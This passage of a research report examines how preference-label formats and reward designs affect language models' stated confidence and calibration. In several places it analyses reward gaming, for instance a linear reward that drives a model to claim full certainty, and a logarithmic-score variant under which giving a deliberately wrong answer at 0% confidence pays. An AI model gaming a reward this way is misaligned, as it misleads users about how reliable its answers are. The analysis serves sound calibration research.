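People also round their probabilities, as the survey of older Americans showed, and their confidence may have only a few levels to begin with. But models probably didn't learn this habit from raters' labels. A rater who is 68% sure that one answer is better, and would call it "about 70%", simply picks that answer, and the label doesn't include the 70%.

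Models can learn human rounding much more directly from their training text than from preference labels, since that text includes many statements such as "I'm 90% sure". A model could learn to round from this text without any preference tuning.

The resemblance is also incomplete. The survey's respondents often answered 50, but Qwen3-32B never stated a confidence below 60 on the film reviews. For a review it couldn't judge, 50 would have been the natural answer.

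Raters could still teach models to round if they often compared answers that stated different numbers and preferred "I'm 90% sure" to "I'm 87% sure". Such comparisons are probably rare, since preference data seldom include confidence scores. Finer labels also wouldn't prevent this rounding, because they would still record the raters' taste for round numbers.

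## Which label formats keep graded uncertainty, and do they help?

To record more of a rater's uncertainty in labels, developers have to decide what the labeling form asks and how training uses the answers. Finer answer options don't help if training ignores the extra detail, and some methods that do use it still let the gaps between responses' scores grow without limit.

### What the rater does

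| Format | Example question | Extra cost | What training can do with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie or "unsure" | "A, B, or no clear winner?" | One more option to consider | Aim for equal scores, or drop the pair |
| Ordered degrees | "Is A slightly better, better or much better?" | A second judgement on each pair | Turn the degree into a margin, a weight, a target or a category |
| Slider or probability | "How likely is it that A is better, from 0 to 100?" | More time from each rater | Use the number as a soft label |
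| Several raters | "A or B?", put to each of them | More raters for each pair | Use the share of votes as a soft label |
| Response time | "A or B?", with a hidden timer | None for the rater | Treat fast choices as stronger preferences |

A "tie" label and an "unsure" label need different treatment. Training the reward model to score two answers equally makes sense if the rater found them equally good. But if the rater couldn't tell whether the Tour de France began in 1903 or 1905, the same training teaches the model to score the right and wrong years alike. Dropping the pair avoids this but discards the information that the question was hard.

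Giving probabilities can take people much longer than picking a category. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) asked 248 people to label small, blurry pictures. Participants named the most likely of ten categories and gave its probability, could do the same for a second category, and ticked any that the picture definitely didn't show. They took a median of 32 seconds per picture, compared with about 1.8 seconds for people who had only picked a category for an earlier dataset.

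The new probability labels came from about 6 people per picture and took roughly 192 seconds of work per picture in total. The earlier simple-choice labels came from about 51 people per picture and took roughly 92 seconds. Image classifiers trained on the two sets performed about equally well. When training used one person's label at a time, calibration error was 0.184 with probabilities and 0.194 with simple choices, a difference about as large as the margin of error.

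Probabilities helped more when each picture had only one label. In that case, the error on a small held-out set was 0.38 with probabilities and 0.45 with simple choices. This matters when few people are qualified to judge, as in medicine. But 18 people could each have made a simple choice in the time one person took to give probabilities, and Collins and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no clear advantage once time is counted.

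A simpler form might have worked nearly as well. The researchers discarded the probabilities from their data to simulate a form on which people only tick the two most likely categories. They estimate that this form would take 77 seconds per picture instead of 192. Its calibration error was 0.180 on the main test set, against 0.184 for the full form. The full form did slightly better on the small held-out set (0.297 against 0.313), but the difference was again within the margin of error.

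The extra time would probably matter less for chatbot answers. If a rater already spends two minutes reading a pair of answers, adding a slider to the form won't make the task take 18 times as long.

### One "slightly better" label in four loss functions

Suppose a rater marks the plain answer "slightly better" than the hedged one, and the reward model currently scores the plain answer 2 points higher. Developers can account for "slightly" in the loss in several ways. Afsharrad and colleagues compare three established methods with their own, which uses ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories.

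In the table, d is the score gap. Developers have used the margin of 1, weight of 1 and target of 0.75 for "slightly better". For ordinal regression, we assume the model has learned that "slightly better" covers gaps from 0.5 to 1.5. The push is the slope of the loss, which shows how strongly a "slightly better" label widens or narrows the gap.

| Method | Loss | Value at d = 2 | Push on the gap | Gap with the lowest loss |
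|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, degree ignored | −log σ(d) | 0.13 | 0.12 wider | No limit |
| Margin of 1 | −log σ(d − 1) | 0.31 | 0.27 wider | No limit |
| Weight of 1 | −1 × log σ(d) | 0.13 | 0.12 wider | No limit |
| Soft target of 0.75 | −0.75 log σ(d) − 0.25 log σ(−d) | 0.63 | 0.13 narrower | 1.10 |
| Ordinal regression | −log[σ(1.5 − d) − σ(0.5 − d)] | 1.63 | 0.44 narrower | 1.00 |

With a soft target or ordinal regression, the label "slightly better" narrows a gap that is already too wide. With a margin or a weight, stronger labels push harder (a margin of 3 for "significantly better" would give a push of 0.73), but even the weakest preference widens the gap, so gaps still grow without limit. With a margin of 1, "slightly better" widens the gap more than a bare choice would.

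Developers have to choose the margin, weight or target by hand because minimising these losses wouldn't produce values that reflect what raters mean by "slightly". If the margin were trainable, it would keep falling, since lowering it always reduces the loss. A trainable weight would go to zero, and a trainable target would rise to 1, after which the gap would widen forever. Developers also have to choose new values if they change the number of categories.

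Ordinal regression can learn its boundaries because the category probabilities must add up to 1. If the model widens the range for "slightly better", it leaves less room for "better" and "about the same", and the loss rises on pairs with those labels. Afsharrad and colleagues still had to set the weight of their penalty on large boundaries by hand, adjusting it for each model and dataset.

The researchers trained reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two Nvidia datasets in which people compared answers on a seven-point scale. They made 12 comparisons, covering three language models, two datasets and two benchmarks. The best version of ordinal regression came first in 7 of them. Soft targets came last among the three established methods in 8. They used a single random seed, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

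Ordinal regression preserved more of the raters' degrees of preference. On 448 held-out pairs, it predicted the label to within one step 72.5% of the time, compared with 37% to 49% for the other reward models, which had boundaries fitted after training. It also ranked answers more accurately than a plain Bradley–Terry model in the one setting where the researchers compared them, making 282 errors on RewardBench instead of 433.

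### How many levels are enough?

Liu and colleagues tested how much each extra label level adds. They used a large reward model to calculate a preference probability for every pair in a public dataset, then randomly generated labels whose average matched that probability. They trained two small reward models on each kind of label, five times each. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, which contains pairs outside the training data.

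| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding a tie provided two thirds of the total gain for Llama and three quarters for Gemma. Among the untrained forecasters discussed earlier, a middle category similarly removed most of the harm from rounding.

The number of levels barely affected how well the reward models' predictions matched the intended probabilities on familiar data. For Llama, the loss was 0.5736 with two levels and 0.5711 with exact probabilities. This fits the theory that coarse labels add only noise when their average is right, but the researchers generated the labels to meet that condition.

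In their other experiment, described earlier, replacing some ordinary labels with ties greatly improved the predicted probabilities but had little effect on accuracy. As the share of ties rose from zero to three quarters, RewardBench accuracy stayed between 75% and 78% for Llama and between 82% and 85% for Gemma, with no steady trend. When every label was a tie, the models learned to predict 50% for every comparison. A moderate share of ties therefore seems mainly to keep a reward model's predicted probabilities from being too extreme.

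Liu and colleagues proposed defining "slightly better" as preferred by 75% of the population, but they didn't test this definition on people. Their five-level labels used 20% and 80% instead of 25% and 75%. Collins and colleagues used a similar prompt, asking participants to consider how 100 crowd workers would label a picture.

A shared definition should make raters' labels easier to compare, but this one could also produce misleading labels. For example, a rater might know that the Tour began in 1903 but expect most people to prefer a confident answer of "1905". That rater would have to favour the wrong answer to follow the guideline honestly.

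### When soft labels make answers worse

DPO can use soft labels too. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* compares three ways of training Google's PaLM 2-XS on the same judgements. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, rated the answers. The soft label was the probability it gave to each answer being better, averaged over both orders of presentation. The two-way label recorded only which answer was more likely to be better.

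Standard DPO used the two-way labels. A second version used the probability as a soft target. The third, called geometric averaging, multiplies the gap by 2p − 1, where p is the soft label:

loss = −log σ((2p − 1)d).

If p is 0.5, the multiplier is zero and the pair has no effect. A soft target of 0.5 would instead pull the two scores together. If p is 0.75, the multiplier is 0.5, which halves the initial push to separate the scores, but the gap can still grow without limit.

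The table shows how often the trained models' answers beat PaLM 2-L's, with PaLM 2-L also acting as the judge.

| Task | Two-way labels | Soft targets | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful conversation | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless conversation | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Everyday plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Everyday plans, strong preferences removed | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

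Soft targets did worse than two-way labels on four of the five tasks, and did worst when most preferences were weak. But on average they predicted most accurately which answer the rater would prefer. When the pairs included answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which weren't in the training data, the accuracy of standard DPO fell from 94% to between 62% and 66%, while soft targets lost less accuracy.

The researchers attribute this to how they generated the answers. They always took the model's most probable next word, so only its top-ranked answer could appear. Soft targets train a model to reproduce the rater's proportions, which can leave a common but mediocre answer ranked first. Two-way labels and geometric averaging push the model harder towards the answers with the highest reward.

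Developers who choose a method by win rate would therefore reject the one that best preserved the rater's uncertainty and choose geometric averaging, which ignores ties and sets no upper limit on the gap for any other pair.

Soft labels also show little uncertainty when the rater is rarely uncertain. When PaLM 2-L rated the original pairs from the popular datasets, most of its probabilities for the preferred answer were between 95% and 100%. The researchers had to create more closely matched pairs to get a wider range of probabilities.

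### Agreement, stated strength and speed

Votes from several raters may be a better guide to the strength of a preference than any one rater's report. Kaufmann and colleagues compared agreement among raters, stated strength, and response time as signals on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair and said whether their preference was slight or clear.

Their method, ResponseRank, uses only the order of the signals. Suppose a rater chose a winner in 10 seconds on one pair and in 40 seconds on another. The faster choice should have the larger gap, and both gaps should be above zero. If the reward model's gaps are s₁ for the fast choice and s₂ for the slow one, the probability of this order is

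e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1).

This comes to 0.49 with gaps of 2 and 1, but 0.22 with gaps of 1 and 2, so training favours a wider gap for the faster choice. The method doesn't need a set conversion from seconds to points. For response times, it compares only choices by the same rater, because some people are slower than others.

Agreement raised accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over the plain Bradley–Terry model. Stated strength raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Response time did poorly, perhaps because raters also had to fill in reasons and other ratings, which made the timings harder to interpret. These results are averages over 30 runs.

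The comparison is somewhat unfair to stated strength, which had only two levels. The method could compare a rater's choices only when the rater had given them different levels. Agreement also combines judgments from four people, which cost four times as much to collect as one person's. And raters can disagree because their tastes differ, even when none of them has any doubt.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* combines stated strength with an estimate of how noisy each prompt is. Its main loss is

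−log σ((d − m)/q),

where m is the margin for the stated strength and q is a number between ½ and 2 that depends on the prompt. With a gap of 2 and a margin of 1, doubling q from 1 to 2 reduces the push on the gap from 0.27 to 0.19. To estimate q, the researchers first trained five preliminary models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and measured how far their gaps on the remaining prompts fell from the margins.

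In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was tuned on HelpSteer3, and its answers to 800 prompts were compared with those of a model tuned by standard DPO. The model tuned with margins alone won 54.8% of the comparisons. Also correcting for answer length raised this to 56.6%, and adding the prompt estimate raised it to 65.3%, so most of the improvement didn't come directly from the strength labels. With a smaller 1B model, margins alone won 50.6%, which is indistinguishable from no benefit.

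The estimate may not measure raters' uncertainty either. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* cautions that q could also reflect a difficult task, an unclear request or errors in the preliminary models.

### Do finer scales mostly record noise?

One objection to finer scales is that raters often contradict themselves, especially on weak preferences, as in the small repeat test described earlier. If raters often reverse a weak preference, the exact strength they assign to it may mean very little.

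The held-out-rater test mentioned at the start, which used the much larger HelpSteer3 dataset, gave more favourable results. The held-out rater agreed with the other raters 96.4% of the time when their preferences were weak, and 100% of the time when their preferences were medium or strong. But the test included only pairs on which all the other raters had picked the same side, so it left out many of the hardest cases.

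Instability can also be a reason to record how strong a preference is. If people often reverse weak preferences, a format that marks them as weak allows training to give them less influence. A two-way format doesn't distinguish them from the reliable ones.

Afsharrad and colleagues tested the effect of noise by altering the labels. Moving every label by one step changed RewardBench accuracy only slightly (80.8% to 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels), and replacing a quarter of the labels at random did no harm. These results suggest that label errors do little damage, but also that accuracy on this benchmark doesn't depend much on the exact degree of preference. If so, the benchmark is a poor test of whether training has preserved fine differences.

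Raters also use scales differently, and some tick "much better" more readily than others. Ordinal regression as tested here learns one set of boundaries for everyone, so it would treat the preferences of raters who seldom tick "much better" as weaker. Comparing each rater's choices only with that rater's other choices avoids this problem but requires enough labels from each person. Defining the categories, as Liu and colleagues suggest, might also help, though some raters would probably interpret "75% of the population" differently too.

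A more fundamental objection to scales is that yes-or-no questions may be more reliable. They are quick to answer, and averaging many answers can reveal a degree of preference that no single rater reported. The MultiPref results give this some support, since agreement among four raters helped more than stated preference strength. But averaging can't correct a rounding habit that all the raters share.

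Asking yes-or-no questions about single answers can reveal more than comparisons do. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study reward models that predict both an average score r and a spread s for each answer. The spread is meant to show how much people's opinions of the answer vary. In these models, the chance that people prefer A to B is

Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

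where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. Comparisons alone can't determine the spread. If the scores differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the formula gives 76%. Doubling the difference and both spreads also gives 76%, so no number of comparisons could tell these two cases apart.

The solution is to ask people whether each answer is above a low standard and whether it is above a high one. For example, the standards might be 0 and 1 on the score scale. If 84% of people put an answer above the low standard and 50% put it above the high one, its average score is 1 and its spread is 1. If the first figure is 69% instead, the average is still 1 but the spread is 2. Two yes-or-no questions are therefore enough to distinguish an answer that people broadly agree about from one they disagree about.

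Fang and colleagues report better reward models and better results after tuning on four datasets with divided opinions. They used other reward models or language models to answer the two extra questions, so the method still needs testing with human raters. The spread also describes opinions of an answer, which may vary with its tone as well as its accuracy.

### What the experiments leave unmeasured

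Most of the experiments described in this section measured how well reward models rank answers or how often a judge preferred the tuned model's answers. None measured how often a tuned language model hedged, or whether its stated confidence matched its accuracy. Afsharrad and colleagues call their reward models better calibrated, by which they mean that the models' scores have smaller errors. Collins and colleagues measured calibration in the usual sense, but for image classifiers.

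Win rates aren't a good substitute, because the judge may give hedged answers lower scores. The HelpSteer3 experiments on prompt noise used a Skywork reward model as their main judge, and Fein and colleagues found that Skywork models strongly favoured plain answers over hedged ones. If finer labels had taught the model to hedge when it was likely to be wrong, such a judge could have scored its answers lower for it.

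The PaLM 2 experiment came closest to testing the overconfidence hypothesis. The researchers turned the same rater's judgements into both two-way and soft labels, then trained the same starting model on each. They measured only preferences between answers, and did not compare the models' stated confidence with their accuracy on factual questions. Even that comparison might not have shown what happens with hesitant human raters, because the rater was a language model that was nearly always sure of its choices on ordinary pairs.

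## What kind of reward teaches a model to state the right confidence?

Even a fine-grained preference label records only how people compare answers. Developers can also reward a model for stating confidence that matches its accuracy. However, a reward can sensibly rank confident right answers first, then hedged right answers, then hedged wrong answers, with confident wrong answers last, and still teach a model to overstate its confidence.

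### Two rewards with the same ranking

Suppose a model states a confidence c between 0 and 1, and earns +c if its answer is right and −c if it is wrong. A confidence of 90% earns or loses 0.9, and a confidence of 60% earns or loses 0.6, so this reward follows the ranking. If the answer has a probability q of being right, the expected reward is

qc − (1 − q)c = c(2q − 1).

When q, the chance of being right, is above one half, the expected reward keeps rising until the stated confidence c reaches 1. A model with a 51% chance of being right therefore maximizes its expected reward by claiming certainty. When q is below one half, it does best by stating zero confidence. A fully trained model would state only these two levels of confidence, so this reward could produce both overconfidence and flattening even without coarse labels.

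The Brier score has a different optimum. Written so that higher is better, it is 1 − (c − o)², where the outcome o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its expected value is

1 − q(1 − c)² − (1 − q)c² = 1 − q(1 − q) − (c − q)².

For a given answer, only the last term depends on c, and that penalty is zero when c = q. The model therefore gets the highest expected reward by stating the honest probability, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. For confidence above 50%, the Brier score also follows the ranking. The table shows both expected rewards for an answer that is 70% likely to be right.

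| Stated confidence | +c or −c | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Raising confidence from 60% to 90% changes the two rewards by different amounts. The first reward rises by 0.30 if the answer is right and falls by 0.30 if it is wrong. The Brier score reward rises by 0.15 if the answer is right and falls by 0.45 if it is wrong.

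Two-way preference labels don't contain this spacing, because even a rater who knows every answer and applies the ranking perfectly supplies only an order. Graded labels could convey it in principle, but raters would have to treat the step from 60% to 90% as three times as important when the answer is wrong as when it is right.

### From OpenAI's ranking to a reward

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk at Berkeley that imitating good answers is not enough to stop models from making things up. He said RLHF could improve both their truthfulness and their ability to express uncertainty.

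OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, contains a ranking much like the one above. From best to worst, it lists five outcomes: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI adds that the ranking doesn't mean models should avoid expressing uncertainty. By default, they should express it in conversational language, without percentages.

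OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new version drops much of the detailed style guidance but still asks models to be truthful about their uncertainty. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI still seems committed to models being honest about uncertainty, but it is less clear whether the company still ranks answers in this exact order.

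To train a model on such a ranking, a developer has to assign a number to each outcome. If the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1, from best outcome to worst, a hedged answer is never the best choice. A confident answer earns more on average when the chance of being right is above 50%, and giving no answer is better when it is below 50%. If the penalty for a confident wrong answer is −4 instead of −1, which still fits OpenAI's ranking, hedging becomes the best choice whenever the chance of being right is between 50% and 87.5%.

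### Corrections that need only preference data

Leng and colleagues showed that reward models favour high confidence scores and proposed two remedies. Both keep the usual tuning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), and work without information about which answers are right.

The first remedy, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. The researchers took existing pairs of chosen and rejected answers, keeping those with a clear difference in quality. They made two copies of each answer and attached a high confidence score to one and a low score to the other, both picked at random. They then trained the reward model R further with the loss

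−log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high)).

The first term teaches the reward model to prefer the high score on a chosen answer, and the second teaches it to prefer the low score on a rejected one.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. When the language model gives an answer with a confidence rating, the procedure removes the rating and scores the remaining text. It compares this score r with a running average of recent scores, m, and calculates the final reward as

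r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5),

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 2 and an answer scores 3. The final reward is 3.8 with 90% confidence and 2.2 with 10% confidence. If the answer scores only 1, 90% confidence gives 0.2 and 10% gives 1.8.

In the best-known result, on the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems, PPO-M lowered Llama 3 8B's ECE by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. The baseline appears to be a model tuned on the same prompts with the uncorrected reward model, since the accuracy gain matches that comparison. That model had an ECE of 0.255, so PPO-M's would be about 0.191. If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, average stated confidence fell only from 99.8% to about 96%, and the rest of the drop in ECE came from better accuracy.

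Neither remedy gives the highest reward for stating the honest probability. In PPO-C, the reward is linear in s, like the +c or −c reward, so the model gets the most reward by stating 100% for answers it expects to score above average and 0% for the rest. Right answers can also score below average, and many will if 90% of the model's answers are right.

PPO-M has a similar problem, though it is less obvious from the formula. Suppose that 70% of the training answers similar to a given answer were chosen and 30% were rejected. The loss is then lowest when the reward for a high confidence score exceeds the reward for a low one by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The reward model will therefore favor the high score for any answer that was more likely chosen than rejected. Since the researchers picked the high scores at random from 7 to 10, the data don't train the model to reward a 7 more than a higher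 score for a borderline answer.

The tuned models didn't reach these extremes. On common-sense questions answered without reasoning, Llama's ECE was 0.046 after PPO-C, compared with 0.173 after ordinary PPO. A model that stated only 0% or 100% could have an ECE that low only if it gave the wrong one for fewer than 5 answers in 100, which would put its AUROC at 0.9 or more. Llama's AUROC was 0.58, so it must have stated values in between. Training probably stopped well before the reward's optimum.

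Llama's AUROC under ordinary PPO was also 0.58, so PPO-C moved the average rating closer to the model's accuracy without making the ratings better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On GSM8K without written reasoning, even the average rating stayed far too high. Llama got about 10% of the problems right after PPO-C, but its ECE of 0.80 implies an average stated confidence of around 91%.

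Still, both remedies lowered ECE on most of the tests with little effect on the models' general ability to follow instructions. They are useful corrections for a biased reward model, although longer training could make the ratings worse.

### Rewarding the honest probability

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used a reward whose optimum is the honest probability:

reward = o − (c − o)².

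The first term is the usual reward for a right answer, and the second is the Brier penalty. The total reward is 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one.

The Brier penalty wouldn't work on its own, because a model could avoid it by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. With both terms, a model that honestly states a probability of q earns q² on average. Damani and colleagues prove that the model earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

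The proof doesn't extend to every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty for a confident error has no limit. If it replaced the Brier penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn zero. The model would have a reason to try only when its chance of being right was above about 65%.

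The researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model reasoned, answered, analysed its uncertainty and then gave a number for its confidence. The table compares the trained model with the untrained one and with a model rewarded only for right answers. The last column shows the average over six other question sets.

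| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Right answers and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for correct answers was wrong 37% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, so it must have stated almost 100% confidence for nearly everything. The Brier penalty removed most of the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. In a second experiment, on mathematics, the penalty reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10.

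However, HotpotQA was a favourable test because the researchers had removed one or both necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model could learn to lower its confidence when a fact was missing. On the other question sets, the model's ECE was less than half that of the model trained only for right answers, but still large.

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (April 2026), Guo, Gu and colleagues used the same reward, writing it as 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p is the model's stated confidence. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The average squared error of the stated confidence was 0.166, compared with 0.230 for always stating 35.8%, so the model had not just learned to give the same low number every time.

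Guo and colleagues also examined how the model arrived at its confidence number. Before training, its internal activity favoured high digits for both right and wrong answers, but after training it favoured low digits for many of the wrong ones. They conclude that the pretrained model already had a signal of reliability, and that training made the stated number reflect it. This fits the earlier evidence that models have information about their errors that doesn't appear in their wording.

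They also tried a ranked reward on a model that could insert a special marker wherever its reasoning seemed unreliable. A right answer earned 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it. Under these rewards, using the marker earns more on average when the chance of being right is below about 57%. The share of wrong answers that carried a marker rose from 38% to 59%. A ranked reward can therefore teach a model to give a useful warning, but the warning has only two levels, and the developer sets the threshold between them by choosing the reward values.

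*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combination of a correctness reward and a Brier penalty, and aims to improve calibration without losing much accuracy.

### When training starts from a few high values

Even a reward that is highest when the model states the right confidence can fail if the model never states it, because in reinforcement learning a model learns only from answers it produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three recent models and found that fewer than 5% had a stated confidence below 50%.

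Training Qwen3-8B with Damani's reward lowered its ECE but did not raise its AUROC. The model had shifted its stated confidence among a few common values until the average was about right. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues prove why rare values are slow to spread. Suppose the model states confidence value i with probability πᵢ and earns uᵢ on average when it does. If J is the average reward over all values, the push on value i is

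πᵢ(uᵢ − J).

Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model states its confidence as 95% in 99 cases out of 100 and as 50% in the other. The push towards 50% is then about 0.002. If the model stated both values equally often, the push would be 0.051, about 25 times as strong. A value the model never states gets no push.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, widens the range with supervised tuning before reinforcement learning. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the answer was right, or 0% if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers were right, the right ones had a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The average target was still 60%, the model's success rate on that question.

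Because 61% of these targets were exactly 0% or 100%, the training sample included the same number of examples for each target value. The model learned what confidence to state from all the examples, but it learned reasoning and answers only from the examples with correct answers, so that it wouldn't copy its own mistakes.

This first stage improved ECE and AUROC for all five reinforcement-learning methods tested, on both mathematics and general questions. With Damani's reward, average ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions. Accuracy rose slightly on both.

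Wang and colleagues also varied the form of the model's stated confidence. The table shows results with Damani's reward after the new first stage.

| Form of confidence | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 0 to 9 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Percentages in steps of 5 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
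| Percentages in steps of 1 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Flattening a model's expressions of confidence to three words made it worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but 21 levels worked almost as well as 101 on that measure. A model that states only multiples of 5 therefore loses little, provided it uses enough of them.

### Hedges matched to a model's own consistency

Most of these methods train a model to state a number on request, whereas OpenAI wants its models to express doubt in ordinary words. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues trained models to do this without an answer key in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025). They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions and measured how often the other samples agreed with each answer. If an answer was consistent with 60% of them, another model rewrote it to include "likely". Answers with agreement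 above 90% got "certain", and those with agreement between 40% and 55% got "possible". They took the ranges from Vogel and colleagues' averages of how people read these phrases.

The researchers then tuned the original model on the rewritten answers. They measured faithfulness, or how closely the confidence an answer expresses matches the consistency of the model's samples. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. Before tuning, OLMo 2 13B scored 0.52, or 0.58 when the prompt asked it to express uncertainty. After tuning, it scored 0.78, with similar results on two other question sets. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

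But Huang and colleagues found that tuned models often repeat a confident wrong answer every time they are asked. This method would teach a model to call those answers "certain", because it matches the wording to the model's token probabilities, including any overconfidence that earlier tuning added. Samples from the base model might be a better guide, since base models' short answers tend to be better calibrated.

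The resulting sentences can also be awkward. One trained model replied that a particular person was "unlikely" to have directed a film, which honestly reports low consistency but is an odd way to answer the question.

### Questions that only people can judge

The methods with the strongest results, Damani's, Guo's and Wang's, all need a known answer that a program can compare with the model's. That works for mathematics and trivia but not for much of what people ask chatbots. According to the RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, developers use preferences when there is no right answer, such as when deciding which of two explanations is clearer.

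Some questions have a right answer that is hard to find, such as whether a piece of legal advice is sound. Raters could judge each answer as right or wrong, and the developer could use their verdicts to compute the Brier score. The model would then learn to predict the verdicts. Suppose 70% of its answers are right, and raters accept all of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. They will accept 85% of the answers, so the model will get the highest average reward by stating 85% confidence.

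Raters should also judge the answer before they see how confident the model is. Hosking's crowd workers marked the fewest errors in assertive answers, so showing the model's confidence could raise the acceptance rate it is supposed to predict. PPO-C avoids this problem by removing the stated confidence before its reward model scores the answer.

Another option is to train a model on questions with known answers and hope that it also learns to state the right confidence on questions without them. Damani's results suggest that the training partly carries over to other question sets, but those questions also had known answers. No one has tested whether a model trained this way would hedge sensibly in medical or career advice.

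### What this implies about coarse labels

In Damani's experiments, each answer was marked right or wrong, which gives one bit of information, as a two-way preference label does. The model still learned to state graded confidence. As with preference labels, a probability can be learned from many similar cases but not from a single one. Coarse labels therefore don't prevent a model from learning calibrated confidence, as long as they record correctness and the reward is highest when the model states its honest probability. Ordinary preference labels, even with finer categories, record which answer a rater liked rather than whether it was correct.

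Overconfidence doesn't seem to require preference labels either. Damani's base model was 40% accurate with an ECE of 0.53, which implies an average stated confidence of up to 93% before any RLHF. Rewarding right answers then pushed its confidence close to 100% without any human raters.

Coarse labels may still contribute to overconfidence in chatbots trained with RLHF. A proper scoring rule penalises excess confidence whatever its cause, so we can't infer from its success how much of the excess came from coarse labels and how much from raters' preference for confident wording.
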